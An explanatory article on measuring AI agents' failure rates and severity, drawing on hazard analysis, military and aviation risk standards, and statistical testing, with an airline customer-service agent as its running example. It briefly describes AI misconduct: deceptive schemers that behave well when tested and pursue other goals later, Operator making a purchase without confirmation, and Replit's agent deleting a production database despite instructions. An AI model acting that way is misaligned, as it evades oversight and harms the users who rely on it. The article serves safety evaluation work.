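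The post also separates a lack of ability from a wrong aim. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may just not know any chemistry. Most of the tasks in the study measured ability, so the bias it found is weak evidence about the goals a model might pursue. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective and a part that comes from choosing the wrong objective, which is one way a wrong aim can arise. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in a capable model with a badly specified objective. For instance, if the airline rewarded its agent for keeping refund costs low, better training might make wrongful denials more consistent.

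The post also criticizes the study for basically assuming away deceptive schemers, models that behave well under observation and pursue a different goal later. In principle, a schemer's failures would count as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted result, but only if they occurred during the test. If an agent protected every address in 1,000 test calls and disclosed addresses to real callers, the test would record no bias and no variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals.

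A more theoretical disagreement is about what to expect from future models. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a tiny share of all possible systems consistently optimise for one goal, so developers would have to work hard to produce one. The post replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which developers have produced by training for it, and that companies are also working hard to build AI that can pursue difficult tasks for a long time. This reply seems strong on overall competence, but it doesn't settle what the remaining failures will look like, which was the study's question.

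According to the post, the original abstract selectively emphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent. One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of the criticism and saying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes its relationship with model size as inconsistent.

### Does question difficulty explain the trend?

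The result for reasoning length is stronger than the one for model size, but the difficulty of the questions might explain most of the trend. Models reason longer about harder questions, and people also make more erratic mistakes when a question is hard.

To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length, so the shorter and longer groups contained the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. The same happened on SWE-bench when they divided runs by the number of actions. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the higher error-incoherence.

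The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers vary more. Some questions may have one tempting short argument that leads to answer B, and several plausible long arguments that lead to A, C or D. Answers reached after longer reasoning would then vary more because of how the question is built. A model may also reason for longer because it is already undecided.

The experiments with reasoning budgets give some reason to doubt that longer reasoning alone makes errors more incoherent. When the researchers let models reason more, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

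An evaluator can therefore treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that another run might give a different answer. Length is a poor indicator of whether the answer is wrong, since the groups with shorter and longer reasoning were about equally accurate.

### When a systematic failure looks random

Whether a failure looks random depends on which conditions the evaluator records, as with the Claude bug that appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same issue affects error-incoherence. The 30 answers to each GPQA and MMLU question came from prompts with ten different sets of worked examples. If one set always led a model to answer B, that effect would count as variance, even though the evaluator could reproduce it by reusing that set. Hägele and colleagues separately counted answers that changed on resampling and answers that changed when the examples changed, and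 found both.

Results for individual questions also help to find the cause of failures. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents that use a scientific simulator, describes a case in which results changed on 59 percent of the questions between reruns, although the overall score had a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points. An agent got some questions wrong every time because of the limits of its ability. Some of the changing results came from the way it navigated the simulator's output, so better interface design might help more than a stronger model.

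### Random and systematic departures in all three categories

Neither kind of failure belongs to one category. The airline's agent could have a random or a systematic version of each:

| Category | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Quality deviation | It sometimes gives the refund amount twice | It ends every message with baggage rules |
| Reliability failure | It denies the same valid refund in three runs out of ten | It denies every valid refund on a partner booking |
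| Safety hazard | It gives an address to one impostor in five | It gives an address to anyone who quotes a booking reference |

Random variation is often harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by agents using six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. The choice and order of tools predicted whether a run succeeded, while differences in the details had no significant effect. Those details could matter more in other settings, such as when an agent enters a refund amount or a drug dose.

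The randomness of a hazard gives passengers little protection from an impostor who keeps calling until one call succeeds. Similarly, a low success rate gives little protection from a criminal who can keep generating attacks. The airline could limit the number of attempts, but one in five first calls would still succeed.

A systematic hazard may be easier to remove once someone finds it, but until then it affects every case that meets its conditions. If the agent always accepts a booking reference as proof of identity, a criminal with 1,000 stolen references can use each one to obtain an address.

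## What makes a departure a safety hazard, and how is its severity graded?

An agent that accepts a booking reference as proof of identity will handle most calls without harming anyone, and its transcripts may look like good service. Evaluators will recognise the hazard only if they have worked out what a stranger could do with someone else's booking reference.

### Working back from the losses

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on her STAMP model. Analysts first list the losses that people want to avoid, such as death, injury or financial loss. They then look for hazards, the system conditions that could lead to one of those losses in bad enough circumstances. Only after that do they ask which actions could create the conditions. For the airline's agent, part of the analysis might look like this:

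| Loss | Condition that could lead to it | Behaviour that creates the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stalks or burgles a passenger | Strangers can learn passengers' addresses and travel dates | The agent accepts a booking reference as proof of identity |
| A passenger has a severe allergic reaction | Passengers rely on wrong information about meals | The agent answers from an old menu |
| The airline loses a large sum | One refund can go out several times | The agent repeats a payment after a timeout |

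Each loss also requires some bad luck, either an impostor calling or the passenger having an allergy. The airline can't control who calls, so its analysts define the hazard as the condition it can control.

In STPA, analysts consider four ways an action can be unsafe. The system may fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The airline's agent could skip the identity check, or release data to someone who has failed it. It could disclose the address before checking. It could also check once at the start of a chat and keep treating the customer as verified after someone else takes over the keyboard. An evaluator who tested only for skipped and failed checks would miss the other two problems.

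In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers at a chemical plant start with a deviation, such as too little coolant, and trace how it spreads through the plant and whether it could cause an incident. Rabanser and colleagues cite HAZOP as one precedent for testing how AI agents perform when conditions change.

An evaluator can trace an agent's departures forward in the same way. The four-paragraph refund message leads to none of the losses in the table. Most wrong denials don't either, since the customer can appeal, but a denial on the day of travel could leave someone stranded abroad without money for another ticket. That denial is a hazard only if the airline includes stranded passengers in its list of losses. Whether to include them is a judgement about what the airline ought to protect, and testing can't settle it.

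### Severity depends on the use

Suppose an AI model wrongly writes that none of the meals on a flight contain nuts. If the model is drafting advertising copy and an editor checks it against the menu, the mistake is small. If the model is a customer-service agent answering a passenger with a nut allergy, the same mistake could kill someone. A grader who sees only the sentence can't tell how severe the mistake is.

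The form of an error is also a poor guide to its severity. A model that summarises hospital notes might invent a remark about the weather, which would be false but harmless. Another summary might contain only true statements but leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. The omission is far more severe, and a grader would have to compare the summary with the full notes to notice it.

Safety engineers usually grade a hazard by its worst credible consequence. If evaluators instead graded what actually happened, the same disclosure would be trivial when the caller is the passenger's husband and severe when the caller is a stalker. If they graded the worst consequence they could imagine, nearly everything would be catastrophic, because a wrong gate number could make a surgeon miss a transplant operation. People can still disagree about what is credible, so it helps to write down that consequence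 for each hazard before anyone grades a transcript.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix combines severity with probability. One of the best known is in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* lists a revision dated 27 September 2023 as the current edition.

The 2012 text has four severity categories, which cover injury, environmental damage and financial loss. A catastrophic outcome includes death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical outcomes include permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal outcomes include an injury that costs someone a working day or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. A presentation from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, shows how these categories combine with the levels of probability:

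| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose that one disclosure in 2,000 leads to an assault that leaves a passenger with a permanent partial disability, which is a critical outcome. At the earlier estimate of 20 disclosures a month, the airline should expect one such assault about every eight years. Over a service life of ten years, the assault is likely to happen at some point, which is roughly what the standard means by "occasional", so the risk is serious. An analyst who calculated the probability per call would get one in ten million, classify it as improbable, and rate the risk as medium. The airline therefore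 has to choose the period or number of calls over which it measures probability before it uses the matrix.

The categories are also broad. A marginal hazard is rated a medium risk whether it is occasional, remote or improbable. In the standard's example figures, occasional means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and improbable means less than 1 in a million, so an occasional hazard is at least a thousand times as likely as an improbable one with the same rating.

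Organisations also use the labels differently. In a 2026 supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the U.S. Air Force labels both the medium and the low risks in this matrix "low". A "low" risk rating for an agent therefore means little unless the evaluator names the matrix.

The standard also has a level for eliminated hazards. The airline could eliminate the hazard of the agent disclosing home addresses by removing them from the records the agent can open. Telling the agent more firmly to keep addresses private would not eliminate the hazard, because the agent could still disclose them.

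Engineers often can't estimate how likely a software function is to fail, so MIL-STD-882E adds another matrix that pairs severity with how much control the software has. The control categories run from autonomous software, which can cause an accident before anyone or anything can intervene, to software that has no effect on safety. The more severe the consequences and the greater the control, the more rigorous the analysis and testing must be.

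This approach seems well suited to AI agents, whose failure probabilities are hard to know in advance. The airline's agent needs more scrutiny if it reads out account data itself than if it drafts replies for staff to send. But the airline should not reduce testing if its staff approve drafts without reading them.

### How aviation links severity to probability

Aircraft designers use the severity of a failure to determine how rare it must be. Rabanser and colleagues describe four classes of failure in aviation certification: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. For large passenger aircraft, a major failure, which might injure some people on board or greatly increase the crew's workload, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one,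 which would usually destroy the aircraft.

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. They found about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave a rate of one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, so the limit for each is one per billion hours.

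An airline could apply this structure to its agent with its own numbers. Suppose it tolerates one minor mistake in 100 calls and makes the limit 100 times stricter for each step up in severity. It would then accept one stranded passenger in 10,000 calls and one disclosed address in a million. An agent that discloses an address in one of every 5,000 calls would have 200 times the accepted rate. Even with the strict identity check described earlier, which lets through about one disclosure in 100,000 calls, the rate would be ten times the limit.

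### Scoring an agent's violations

Rabanser and colleagues propose a safety score that combines two others, compliance and harm severity. A judge model, GPT-4o, checks the transcript of each run against a list of constraints and records any violations. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. To calculate harm severity, the researchers give each violating run a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity, and subtract the average of these weights from 1, so a higher score means milder violations.

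In these terms, the safety score is

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Suppose an agent violates a constraint in 10 runs out of 100, with eight low-severity violations (weight 0.25) and two high-severity ones (weight 1). Its compliance is 0.90. The average weight is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/10, or 0.4, so its harm severity score is 0.6 and its safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.96. If engineers fix all eight low-severity violations, compliance and safety both rise to 0.98, but the harm severity score falls to 0 because only the high-severity violations are left. An evaluator who saw only that score would think the agent had become much more dangerous.

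If one run contains several violations, only the most severe counts. This stops a series of minor violations from outweighing a disastrous one. However, a run that discloses 1,000 addresses can get the same weight as a run that discloses one.

On tau-bench's airline tasks, the researchers check that the agent makes no unauthorised changes, handles the right amounts of money, verifies the customer's identity and resists pressure to bend the rules. The judge's instructions also account for context. For example, it is not a violation to tell passengers the details of their own booking or to refuse a cancellation that the rules forbid.

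The financial constraint covers refunds larger than the customer's payment, wrong credits and wrong charges. It doesn't cover refusing a refund that is due. The airline's three wrong denials in ten would therefore probably reduce the agent's accuracy and consistency without affecting its safety score. Overpaying a refund by $20, however, would count as a safety violation.

The severity weights don't match the judge's instructions. The judge scores each error from 0 to 10 and is told to treat scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the researchers count scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium severity, with a weight of 0.5, and give full weight only to scores above 8, such as those for lost data. Reading out a passenger's address would therefore usually count half as much as destroying a booking record. This may be the wrong way round for the airline,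 which can restore a booking from a backup but can't undo the disclosure of an address.

### What did the agents get wrong?

On tau-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models violated constraints much less often than older ones. Financial errors were the most common violation for every model. High-severity violations were rare but still occurred. When the researchers removed the benchmark's flawed tasks, safety scores improved for almost all agents, which suggests that those tasks had produced some of the apparent violations.

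Princeton's results pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* show how far the improvement goes. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from March 2024.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Average severity weight of violations | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.1% | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The newer models violate constraints about a tenth as often, but their violations are only slightly milder on average. Nearly all of the gain in the safety score comes from the drop in the number of violations.

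The difference between the two GPT models is too small to be meaningful. The published percentages fit 78 runs per model, or three for each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five runs per task. If there were 78, GPT-5.5 committed violations in five runs and GPT-5.2 in four. If the severity figures cover the same runs, each model must have had one or two runs with a high-severity violation to produce the published averages. That is a small number, but these were ordinary customer-service tasks and each model had only 78 runs.

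Scores that combine different tasks can hide a weakness in one of them. On Princeton's leaderboard, which combines tau-bench with GAIA, no agent has a safety score below 0.77, but Claude 3 Haiku scores only 0.55 on the airline tasks. An airline should look at scores on the tasks closest to its own use.

### Different risks with the same score

Frequent minor violations and rare severe ones can produce the same safety score. For example, an agent with low-severity violations in 20 percent of runs and one with high-severity violations in 5 percent both score 0.95. Over 10,000 runs, the first might make 2,000 small billing errors that staff can correct, while the second might permanently delete 500 customers' records.

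The scores match because the weights treat one high-severity violation as equal to four low-severity ones. Aviation's limits imply a much steeper scale, in which each step up in severity must be 100 times rarer. With weights in that proportion, the agents look very different:

| Agent | Score with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | Score with weights of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% low-severity violations | 0.95 | 0.99998 |
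| 5% high-severity violations | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The steeper weights, however, make an agent that mishandles one customer in five look almost perfect. Evaluators can avoid both problems by setting a separate limit on the rate at each level of severity. Rabanser and colleagues publish a breakdown by level and say in their blog post that they are still working on how to measure safety.

### Why do violations without harm count?

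A near miss is a hazardous event that happens to cause no harm, such as when an agent skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be genuine. Rabanser and colleagues count this as a violation because compliance measures whether the agent followed the rules, whatever the outcome.

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than actual harm. Suppose the agent skips the check on 2 percent of calls, and one call in 1,000 comes from an impostor. In a test of 500 realistic calls, evaluators should see about ten skipped checks. They would need about 50,000 calls to expect one skipped check on a call from an impostor. An evaluator who recorded only harmful disclosures would probably conclude from the 500 calls that the agent was safe.

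OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Even if the amount is small, the same omission could authorise a much larger payment. Rabanser and colleagues argue that compliance testing would have detected this problem. They also argue that measuring the severity of errors would have given warning of another incident, in which Replit's programming agent deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They drew these conclusions in hindsight, without testing the systems involved. An evaluation could have caught these failures only if its tasks gave the agent a chance to spend money or delete data.

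Not every broken rule is a near miss. For example, Princeton's default constraints limit how often an agent may call other software, and exceeding those limits may slow a service down without endangering anyone. A rule belongs in a safety score if breaking it could create one of the conditions in the hazard analysis. The airline would therefore include the identity check but probably not a rule about message length.

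Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a similar database for AI agents that records the severity, cause and conditions of each failure. A fall in the number of reports would need careful interpretation, because it could happen when a system becomes safer or when people stop reporting.

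### Who grades the severity?

Judge models make it affordable to grade thousands of runs, but a larger share of their flags are false when violations are rarer. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and the judge misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly flags 3 percent of clean runs. It will flag 80 real violations and 297 clean runs, so almost four in five of its flags will be false. People can check the 377 flagged transcripts, but they won't find any of the 20 missed violations unless they also read a sample of the runs the judge passed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be unreliable and name human-validated safety measures as future work.

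Human experts disagree too, and a high rate of overall agreement can make their grades look more dependable than they are. If two doctors each review the same 100 errors in AI-written hospital summaries and each label 20 as severe, they might agree that 10 are severe and 70 are not, for an agreement rate of 80 percent. But two doctors who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 68 percent of the errors on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8).

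Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The number of severe errors is 10 if both doctors must call an error severe and 30 if either can, so an evaluator who reports only one of these counts should explain the rule behind it.

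Discussion can resolve some disagreements, such as when one doctor assumed a pharmacist would check the prescription and the other didn't. It helps to give graders the same description of how the summary will be used, including who reads it and what happens next.

### What do safety benchmarks leave out?

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for unsafe behaviour, often prompts that ask a model for something harmful. Some benchmarks use the results to grade models. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, bases its grades largely on how a model's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference system.

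A relative grade makes models easy to compare but gives little information about absolute risk. Suppose the reference system responds unsafely to 2 percent of test prompts and another model to 0.8 percent. The second model would look good by comparison, but if users sent it a million similar prompts, it would produce 8,000 unsafe responses. The rate also wouldn't show whether those responses contained careless investment tips or instructions for a weapon.

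Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason at all. Yu and colleagues recommend following fields with established severity scales, such as trauma medicine, which grades injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

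A similar criticism applies to the weights used by Rabanser and colleagues, who describe their choice of metrics as subjective and don't justify the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Yu and colleagues also warn against treating a benchmark's failure rate as the probability of harm in real use. That probability depends on how often people send the kind of request the benchmark tests, just as the number of disclosures at the airline depends on how often impostors call.

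Yu and colleagues show how an evaluator might go further by combining failure rates with estimates of how common the requests are and how much each kind of harm costs. They estimate a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. The estimate is rough, but to produce it, evaluators must state their assumptions about exposure and severity, which a pass rate leaves out.

Many benchmarks also measure a proxy for harm, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. If the airline's agent refused every request, it would get a perfect score on a test of impostor calls but could leave genuine passengers stranded.

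Their broadest objection concerns risks that nobody tests for. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions. Another 33 searched for new examples of known kinds of risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one worked. Only two searched for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 benchmarks specified which risks they left out.

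The usual tests are still useful despite these counts. A pass/fail result is adequate when every failure has about the same consequence, and a fixed list of known tricks can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Standard tests for unanticipated risks are hard to build, because a risk is known once someone has written a test for it. Hazard analysis can partly fill this gap, since the airline can decide that no stranger should obtain a passenger's address even if nobody yet knows how an agent might be tricked into revealing it.

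## How much testing shows that a severe failure is rare?

The airline would accept one disclosed address in a million calls. Suppose its evaluators make 500 test calls and the agent discloses no addresses. An agent that meets the limit would almost certainly produce that result, but many agents that exceed the limit would too. An agent that disclosed an address in one call out of 1,000 would still disclose none in 500 calls about 61 percent of the time.

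### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators can use this to work out how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. They usually set the bar at a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

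Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, and showing that it meets the airline's limit of one in a million takes 3 million. A few hundred runs can be enough to compare the quality of two versions, especially when both answer the same requests. But 500 clean runs only show that the agent discloses an address in fewer than one call in 167. At 100,000 calls a month, that could still mean up to 600 disclosures a month.

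A good agent can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the claimed one in 10,000, it still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. The evaluators could plan to allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

The runs also have to be independent. If the evaluators write 300 impostor scripts and run each 100 times, they have 30,000 runs but only 300 different situations. For a systematic failure, the limit is therefore 3/300, or 1 percent.

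### What do other industries require?

The safety standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that has to act only occasionally, each level limits the probability of failure on demand. For one that works continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three gives the minimum amount of clean testing that would support each limit:

| Level | Failures on demand, fewer than | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Clean operation |
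|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The airline's strict identity check, which fails on 1 percent of impostors, would reach only level 1.

Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this limit, one critical system would still have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

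### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 argue that engineers can't establish rates this low for complex software by testing it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If the system only just met that requirement, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. With ten copies, which Butler and Finelli think is a realistic maximum for expensive equipment, the average wait would be about 114,000 years.

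Engineers can try to save time by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system.

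This argument applies less strongly to an airline agent than to flight software, because the agent handles each call separately and the airline can run thousands of copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. If each test call cost 10 cents, the 3 million calls needed for the airline's limit would cost $300,000. Testing to a limit of one in a billion would cost $300 million.

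Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also reject the view that engineers should stop using probabilities because they can't demonstrate very low ones. They consider it a useful result when a calculation shows little reason to be confident in a system.

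### Harder tests

Evaluators can reduce the number of runs they need by testing only calls where the failure can happen. If one call in 1,000 comes from an impostor, 3 million ordinary calls include about 3,000 impostor calls, and the rest provide little evidence about disclosure to strangers. The evaluators could test just 3,000 impostor calls. If the agent disclosed no addresses in those calls, they could be about 95% confident that it would disclose an address to fewer than one impostor in 1,000, and so in fewer than one call in a million.

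The saving depends on the estimate of how often impostors call, and the test impostors have to be as persuasive as the real ones.

Pan and colleagues describe three forms of accelerated testing for AI systems. Evaluators can run more tasks in less time, give the system harder or corrupted inputs, or make its environment worse, for example by making tools fail. For agents, they suggest planting misleading content, corrupting the agent's memory and offering it tools it isn't allowed to use. They recommend these tests mainly to find out how performance degrades and whether the system detects, contains and recovers from a failure.

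Turning the results into a failure rate for normal use is much harder. Engineers who test a mechanical part at high temperature may know how heat speeds up its wear, so they can convert hours of testing into years of normal use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, not because an identifiable stress gets too high. If an agent fails in 5 percent of runs when 20 percent of its tool calls time out, testers can't divide that failure rate by a known factor to get the rate in normal use.

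### Extrapolating from the tail

Evaluators can also look for signs of failure in runs that didn't fail. A model might refuse a dangerous question in one test but give a harmful answer to the same question once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it for a small set of questions, then use the highest estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

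The method converts each question's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces a harmful answer on a given try, into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. On this line, −log p for the worst question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of the 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7 percent of the time, even though none of the original 1,000 did so more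 than about once in 10,000 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

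Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers, and in 75 percent of cases the method correctly predicted when the worst question would produce a harmful answer on more than half of its runs.

The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues didn't test them on questions from a different source, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They expect the line to extend to billions of questions, but have checked it over at most a thousandfold range. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual questions can also change the forecast.

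Later methods try to make rare failures more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer to a question one time in ten, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write those answers. The original's rate is then about one in 100,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but it can miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

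*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. The method draws random prompts, keeps the ones with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the prompts produce the event after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations, but only for excessively long and repetitive output. A mathematical procedure chooses the strings of tokens used as prompts, and the results depend heavily on that procedure. The researchers therefore say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often failures happen in real use.

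### Safeguards that limit the damage

The airline can also reduce the testing it needs by using a conventional program to block every refund above $500. Evaluators would then check that program, which is short and follows fixed rules, instead of running the agent millions of times to show that it rarely pays out $50,000. Pan and colleagues also recommend narrow permissions and reversible transactions, which limit the damage in a similar way.

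Safeguards that sometimes fail can still help when combined. Suppose the agent tries to disclose an address to one impostor in 100, and a separate filter misses one disclosure in 1,000. If the agent and the filter fail independently, one impostor in 100,000 gets an address. The evaluators could support the agent's failure rate with about 300 runs without a failure and the filter's with about 3,000, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300,000.

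But independence is a strong assumption. If the filter is a language model that believes the same false stories as the agent, it might miss half of the agent's disclosures, and one impostor in 200 would then get an address. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side, since proving that the programs fail independently at very low rates would take an impractical amount of testing. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together.

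### When the judge makes more mistakes than the agent

All of these calculations assume that evaluators can recognise a failure. Suppose 10 runs in 100,000 contain a hazard, and a judge model catches 90 percent of hazards and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs, which would be respectable for many grading tasks. It will flag 9 hazards and about 1,000 clean runs, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An evaluator who reported the share of flagged runs as the hazard rate would overstate it about a hundredfold.

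People would need about 84 hours to read the 1,009 flagged transcripts, at five minutes each, and pick out the 9 hazards. Looking for the tenth hazard by sampling the nearly 99,000 unflagged runs is less practical. Reading a random 3,000 of them and finding nothing would show only that fewer than one in 1,000 contains a hazard, so up to 99 of the unflagged runs could still contain one.

Measuring how often the judge misses hazards is more efficient. The evaluators can give the judge, say, 100 transcripts that they know contain a hazard. If it catches 90, they can divide the 9 confirmed hazards by 0.9 and estimate that there were 10 in total. Because 9 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 19 per 100,000 runs. The estimate also depends on the planted hazards being as hard to spot as the real ones.

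Epidemiologists have a formula for correcting the results of an imperfect medical test, and it works for judge models too:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the formula gives (0.010089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 0.0001, which is the true rate. But if the evaluators had measured the judge's 1 percent false-flag rate as 0.9 percent, the formula would give about 122 hazards instead of 10. If they had measured it as 1.1 percent, the answer would be negative. Errors of this size are likely, because even a test on 10,000 clean transcripts would leave a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

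The formula is much more useful for common problems than for rare hazards, where people have to check the flags. If 10 percent of runs contained a violation, the same error of 0.1 percentage points would change the estimate only from 10 percent to about 10.1 percent.

When the judge misses hazards, the rule of three also requires more clean runs. A claim that hazards occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs needs about 33,000 clean runs instead of 30,000 if the judge catches 90 percent of hazards, and 60,000 if it catches half. If the judge never detects a particular kind of hazard, no number of clean runs can show that this kind is rare.

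### Counting failures after release

Real use produces far more runs than any test. An airline that takes 100,000 calls a month will have 3 million after two and a half years, but any failure in those calls affects an actual passenger. The airline can limit this risk by starting with a small share of calls, or with the agent's most dangerous permissions switched off. Littlewood and Strigini mention the related option of accepting less strict requirements early in a system's life and openly treating this as a decision about acceptable risk.

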